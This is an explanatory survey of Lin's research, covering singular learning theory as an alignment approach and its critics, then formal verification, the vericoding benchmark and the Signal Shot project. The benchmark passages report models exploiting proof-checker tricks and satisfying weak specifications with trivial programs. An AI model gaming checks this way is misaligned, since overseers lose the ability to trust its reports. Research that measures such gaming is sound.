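Lin's motivation for this work came from SLT, which derives the learning coefficient from the geometry of relative information. In the abstract of the summit talk, *All you need is relative information* (2023), he hoped that generalising relative information would allow the same kind of analysis in spaces unrelated to statistics. *Singular Learning, Relative Information and the Dual Numbers* (Lin, 2024), given in October 2024, still introduced the subject through Watanabe's theory. None of these talks applies the construction to an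 alignment problem.

### Objections to SLT as an approach to alignment

Other researchers have argued more specifically than Lin for using SLT in alignment. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, start from the observation that most alignment methods work by changing the training data. They consider two solutions that a network might learn, a simple one that is misaligned and a complex one that is aligned and fits the data better. For large n, a Bayesian learner favours the solution with the lower value of

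n · loss + λ log n,

where n is the number of examples and λ is the local learning coefficient. If the simple solution has λ = 10 and a loss 0.01 higher than the complex one, which has λ = 50, the learner favours the simple solution until it has seen about 43,000 examples. Data that describe the intended behaviour perfectly could thus still produce the wrong behaviour for part of training.

Joar Skalse, who attended the summit, doubted that SLT explains which solutions networks learn. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023) focuses on why a network with 500,000 parameters, trained on 50,000 images, does well on new images, when a polynomial with as many parameters would be expected to do badly. SLT shows that with enough data, parameter settings with low learning coefficients dominate. Skalse objects that these settings need not represent simple functions. Whether they do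 depends on how the model turns parameters into functions, and the general theory makes no assumption about that.

Skalse illustrated this with polynomials up to degree four. The constant term is one parameter, the coefficient of x is a product of two, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. Given the single data point (1, 1), both the constant function 1 and x⁴ fit, and Skalse argued that the model would favour the more complex function. The example doesn't quite work, because by the theorem in Lin's thesis, each of the five coefficients adds ½ to the learning coefficient whether it is zero or not. Both functions therefore have a learning coefficient of 5/2, and the multiplicity favours the constant. The example is easily repaired by making the constant term the cube of a parameter. The learning coefficient is then 13/6 for x⁴ and still 5/2 for the constant function, so the theory favours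 x⁴.

In the comments, Murfet accepted that such models exist. He wrote that SLT comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than it seems to need can generalise at all, but is far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so on real data. He had met people at the Berkeley meeting who thought SLT had already explained why neural networks generalise on real data, and he said Skalse's criticism of how its supporters had presented it was fair. Skalse replied that this was exactly the criticism, and agreed that SLT could help explain sudden changes during training.

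The two therefore disagreed little about the mathematics. The gap still matters for alignment, because safety depends on what a network does in situations unlike its training. Lin's statement is easier to defend than the stronger claims, because he offered SLT as a way to understand learning, not as a guarantee of what a network will learn.

There are also doubts about whether the theory's conditions hold in practice. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* points out that the theory's formulas become exact only with enough data, and that the errors before then could be enormous in a network with many parameters. Engineers also train networks by gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters step by step, rather than by Bayesian updating. Hoogland (2025) acknowledged this gap in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*. He makes predictions for an idealised Bayesian learner and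 then tests them on real networks.

### The programme since the summit

Much of that testing has come from Timaeus, a research organisation that Hoogland, van Wingerden and others launched in October 2023. In its first progress report, Timaeus described accurate estimates of the local learning coefficient in networks with up to 100 million parameters, but only for deep linear networks, a simplified type. A small language model with 3 million parameters passed through distinct stages during training, some of which were barely visible in its error curve. Murfet told Filan in 2024 that nobody yet knew whether such stages matter in very large models.

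Researchers have since applied the methods to larger systems. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) lists applications to Pythia, a family of open language models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores another model's answers during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of ways to study the inner workings of networks, includes the local learning coefficient. These results show that the theory's quantities can be measured at scale, which was in doubt early on, but they are weaker evidence that the measurements make an AI system safer.

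Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team formed a nonprofit in June 2026. It was first called Sequent and was renamed Resolution within weeks. In *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*, Irving explained that the new name refers to both a method of proof in logic and the resolution of singularities, on which Watanabe's theory depends.

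Resolution treats SLT as one of several approaches, any of which could fail. Its founders expect the theory to show when to intervene in training, but not what behaviour to aim for, so they plan to combine it with other work, such as methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. They have far more money than the field had in 2023. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* (2026) describes $108 million in base funding and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Lin, who by then was working on software verification at the Beneficial AI Foundation, is not among the founders Resolution names.

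## Program synthesis and formal verification as a route to safety

Lin worked on proofs and programs for databases and office tasks before he turned to safety. At SUTD, he and his students used dependent type theory to build systems that could justify their answers. By 2024, he was arguing that formal proofs could protect critical infrastructure from attack.

### A question as a type

A knowledge graph is a database of facts that each link two things by a relation, such as "Sasha has father Barack". The standard web format for these graphs puts few limits on what people enter, so it would accept Barack as the father of Chicago. In *Dependently Typed Knowledge Graphs* (2020), Lai, Ng, Lin and colleagues rebuilt such a graph in Coq (now called Rocq), a proof assistant, which helps people write formal proofs and checks every step.

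Their example is the Obama family. The type Person has four members: Barack, Michelle, Malia and Sasha. For any two people x and y, the members of the type FatherOf x y are pieces of evidence that y is the father of x. FatherOf Sasha Barack could have two members, a birth certificate and a DNA test. If the type is empty, the graph treats the claim as false. Chicago is not a Person, so Coq rejects any statement about Chicago's father.

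To ask who Sasha's father is, the user defines a new type whose members each pair a person with a proof that this person is Sasha's father. Answering the question means constructing such a pair. Coq first reduces the task to finding evidence for FatherOf Sasha y, with y still unknown. It then searches the stored evidence, finds a match, fills in Barack for y, and returns the name with its evidence.

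This is more useful when an answer combines several facts. The graph has no direct evidence about Malia's father, but it records that Michelle is Malia's mother and Barack is Michelle's husband. Given a rule that a mother's husband is the father, Coq can infer that Barack is Malia's father, and the proof shows how. Coq guarantees only that an answer follows from the facts and rules people put in, so the answer can still be wrong if one of them is false, as this rule is for some families.

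### Sharing out the work

Ng, Lin and two colleagues applied type theory to office work in a scheme called Group-Assign. Each intent is a type. "Group" gathers the relevant information, and "Assign" matches each intent with a person or an AI system that can carry it out. For example, a complaints department might have an AI system sort letters and a person approve refunds. Lin writes in *Program Synthesis* that the scheme took second place for the best "blue sky" idea at HCOMP 2020, a conference on human computation.

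*A Blockchain-Based Approach for Collaborative Formalization of Mathematics and Programs* (Lim, Monnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a system in which people and machines earn rewards for filling gaps in each other's formal proofs. A blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly, records who contributed what and when, so contributors can publish a partial result without losing credit for it.

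In the paper's example, a client wants a sorting program and posts this statement:

for every list l of numbers, there is a list l′ that is in order and is a rearrangement of l.

A proof in Coq has to show how to construct l′, so Coq can extract a working program from it. One person starts a proof by induction, which leaves two gaps: sorting the empty list, and adding one number to an already sorted list. An AI tool called CoqHammer fills the first gap but fails on the second, which is left to other contributors. The finished proof amounts to insertion sort, which puts the numbers in place one at a time.

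A proof that splits the list in half gives merge sort instead. Both programs satisfy the statement, but sorting a million numbers in random order takes roughly 250 billion comparisons with insertion sort and about 20 million with merge sort. The client may therefore want to pay for more than one proof. If each new proof earns half as much as the one before, the total never reaches twice the first reward. Lim and colleagues had not yet built the full system, and they left much of the game theory behind the rewards to future work.

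Lin's aims at the time went well beyond sorting. On a slide for the Topos colloquium talk *Proofs as programs*, Lin (2021) gave the goal as "open protocols for decentralized embodied intelligence" and presented sensor networks and deep learning as a nervous system for smart cities.

### Correct by construction

In *Parametric typeclasses aid generalization in program synthesis*, Lin (2022) wanted a person to state a programming goal, such as sorting, and the machine to break it into smaller goals using general strategies such as divide and conquer. He thought the usual way of writing formal proofs made these strategies hard for a machine to learn, because it starts with small pieces and gives each special case its own name. A learning system might then associate a success with one particular function and miss the general principle. Lin proposed grouping related cases under a general name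 and letting Coq find the one that fits.

Language models usually write code one token (a short piece of text) at a time. In *AI-assisted coding*, a talk at a workshop with Chapman University, Lin (2024) argued that it is better to build a program correctly from the start, an approach called "correct by construction" programming.

Suppose a language model writes a merge sort with a small mistake. When the two halves begin with the same number, the program keeps only one copy. It sorts (3, 1, 2) correctly, so a quick test may miss the mistake, but it turns (2, 1, 2) into (1, 2).

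A programmer who works by construction starts from the specification, with a gap where the program should be. The programmer fills this gap with a plan to split the list, sort each half and merge the results. The plan leaves a smaller gap with its own specification, which is to turn two sorted lists into one sorted list that contains everything in both. The faulty merge cannot fill that gap, because nobody can prove that it keeps every number. The programmer therefore finds the mistake at the step where it was made, before the program is finished.

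In *Refine yourself a code for great good!* (Lin, 2025), he extended the idea to repairing and upgrading software. In this approach, incomplete programs and incomplete proofs are the same kind of object. Each has specifications for the whole and for its gaps, so different people or machines can work on different gaps. A language model can still fill a gap token by token, as long as a checker tests the result.

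### The case for verified infrastructure

Lin's 2024 report with Atlas Computing, a nonprofit that supports the development of verification tools, was a roadmap co-written with Evan Miyazono and Daniel Windham. Lin set out the argument that September for the Topos seminar, saying that critical infrastructure is vulnerable to attacks and accidents and that the risks are growing. Formal verification would make it much safer, but has been too expensive for all but the simplest or most critical parts. Lin argued that AI could make verification widespread within years, which would give defenders an advantage over attackers. In an earlier abstract, *Formal AI-assisted code specification and synthesis*, Lin (2024) called formal verification "our best bet" for protecting society's technical systems, especially from human or AI-assisted attacks.

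Atlas Computing's *The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification* supports the same argument with examples. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded a verified system that kept an autonomous aircraft secure against attackers who had physical access to it. By one project's estimate, verified code cost about twice as much as a comparable unverified system, though a single project is weak evidence about costs in general. GitHub's Copilot cut the time for a software project by 55% in one experiment, but people with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code in a 2022 study.

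Atlas Computing also worried about AI systems that can find a flaw and write both the patch and the attack. Attackers would benefit, because patches take time to install. Atlas Computing called for tools that turn ordinary language into formal specifications, help people compare specifications and spot overlooked cases, generate programs from specifications, and prove that the programs comply.

Infrastructure also depends on things outside the software. A proof about an aircraft's control program may assume that the speed sensor works, but ice can make it fail. *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) argues that a proof that a system is safe in a model of the world doesn't show that the model is accurate, since reality is partly unknown. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a software testing library with about a million users, and likes formal verification as one method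 among several. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had proposed that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that the DNA they make is safe for people. Hatfield-Dodds replied that biologists know far too little about human biology for such a proof.

The objection applies less to much of what Lin wanted to protect. Many attacks exploit software errors, and an encryption routine has an exact mathematical description that requires no model of biology. But a proof that the routine returns the right number doesn't cover how long it takes, and attackers can sometimes work out a secret key from the timing.

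### The vericoding benchmark

In September 2025 Bursuc and colleagues, including Lin, published what was then the largest benchmark for "vericoding", in which a language model is given a formal specification and writes both a program and a proof that the program meets it. Lin's share of the work is unclear because the main text does not list the thirteen authors' individual contributions.

The benchmark has 12,504 specifications, of which 7,141 are in Lean, 3,029 in Dafny and 2,334 in Verus, which checks Rust programs. About half of the 12,504 are new. Lean is a proof assistant like Coq, in which the user guides the proof. Dafny and Verus use an automatic solver for much of the proof. The researchers collected tasks from earlier benchmarks, programming exercises and the documentation of mathematical software. They removed any existing solutions and used language models to translate specifications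 between the languages.

Each model received a specification with gaps for the program and the proof. A script searched each answer for tricks, such as a command that makes the proof checker accept an unproved claim, and then the checker tested it. A model that failed was given the error messages and tried again, up to a total of five attempts, or ten for a difficult set on arithmetic with very large numbers. This is closer to generating a whole program and then checking it than to the step-by-step construction Lin prefers.

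The main results cover between 2,100 and 2,400 tasks in each language:

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 68% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Rust with Verus | 31% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 18% (GPT-5) | 27% |

In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk that November, Tegmark (2025) quoted the higher figures, which combine the successes of all nine models. Each model alone solved far fewer tasks. Tegmark also said that success on an easier test, in which the program already exists and the model only has to prove it correct, had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. The 68% was one model's score, but the 96% again combines several models' successes. The best single model reached 89%, still a large improvement.

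Bursuc and colleagues attributed the low rate in Lean mainly to models having been trained more on mathematical theorems than on programs. Verus proofs must handle machine details, such as numbers that grow too large for the space a computer gives them.

The researchers also inspected a random sample of successful solutions, five for each language and source. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations. In almost a quarter of these successes, the model's program met the specification as written, but the specification didn't describe the intended task. Better provers won't solve this problem, and a more capable model may be better at finding the trivial program that a weak specification allows. Bursuc and colleagues put the responsibility on the people who write specifications.

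### From small tasks to Signal

Most tasks in the benchmark need fewer than 100 lines of code, and the models tested on it are now old. A programmer added 26 tasks in SPARK, a language for high-reliability software. *SPARK is now in the vericoding benchmark* reports that a 30-billion-parameter model on a desktop computer solved 25 of them. The sample is small, and the tasks came from the Dafny set, where models already did best.

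Lean (2026) describes a larger project, in which the computer scientist Ilya Sergey verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for blockchain contracts. A borrow checker rejects programs that could misuse references to data. Sergey used Claude to produce 39,000 lines of formal definitions and proofs in 27 working days, about four to five times as fast as the estimated five to six months without AI. The proofs still needed new ideas from a person. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering.

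AI systems were already strong at mathematical proofs in 2025. According to Bursuc and colleagues, the Seed-Prover system proved 78.1% of past mathematics olympiad problems that people had put into formal language. Together with a companion system for geometry, it also solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. But in *GSAI Seminar March 2026*, which announced a talk by benchmark co-author Theodore Ehrenborg, Lummis (2026) cautioned that techniques for proving mathematical theorems do not carry over directly to software. An olympiad problem is also a single statement whose meaning mathematicians agree on, whereas someone has to decide what each part of a large program should do.

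The Beneficial AI Foundation is trying to do this for the messaging service Signal. At a workshop in Paris in April 2026, it announced the project, called Signal Shot, with the organisation that develops Lean (Bhargavan 2026, *Software Verification in Lean*). Lin presented the project's stages there, according to slides by Tegmark and the foundation. Some participants model Signal's protocols and possible attackers to prove security properties. Others translate Signal's Rust code into Lean and prove that individual functions work. Later stages will connect these two efforts and cover whole messaging sessions and combinations of protocols.

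One function in the slides does arithmetic on a large number stored in five pieces. Its code is written for speed, which makes it hard to check by reading. The specification requires that the output and the input leave the same remainder when divided by a fixed prime p, and that each piece stays below a limit. For example, if p were 19, the function could turn 40 into 2, because both leave a remainder of 2.

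In this project, people write the specifications, AI agents can write the proofs, and Lean checks the proofs. The foundation's VeriLib tools show which functions have proofs and list every unproved assumption. Outsiders can see what they are trusting and challenge it, but a specification could still be wrong. In April the team was still asking for help with both specifications and proofs.

### Verified code and untrusted networks

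None of this work verifies a neural network. Hatfield-Dodds argued that even a network with a few billion parameters is far too large for formal verification tools. A proof also can't safely treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact to simplify the problem, because rounding can cause errors.

The Beneficial AI Foundation's plan avoids the problem by deploying verified code in place of a network. Tegmark defended the plan by saying that if the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio invented an algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station, nobody would put Bengio at the controls. They would ask for the code and verify it. The checker could be as short as 300 lines of Python, so people wouldn't have to trust the network or read its proof.

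The proposal depends on how much of a network's knowledge can be turned into code. Tegmark conjectured that the share grows as networks become more intelligent. Hatfield-Dodds doubted that explicit software could match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Recognising a pedestrian in a photograph is a good test. Even if someone could turn a network's method into code, proving it correct would require an exact definition of what a pedestrian looks like, which nobody has.

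Hatfield-Dodds also thought that keeping AI as a mere tool would offer little protection. A user can turn the tool into an agent simply by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying it out. Proofs about the programs the tool writes would not reveal the agent's goals.

This criticism applies less to Lin's 2024 argument, which was about defending infrastructure rather than controlling the aims of AI systems. Even an AI system with harmful aims would find fewer flaws to exploit in verified infrastructure. Hatfield-Dodds also broadly favoured using AI to produce verified software, but not as a substitute for other safety work.
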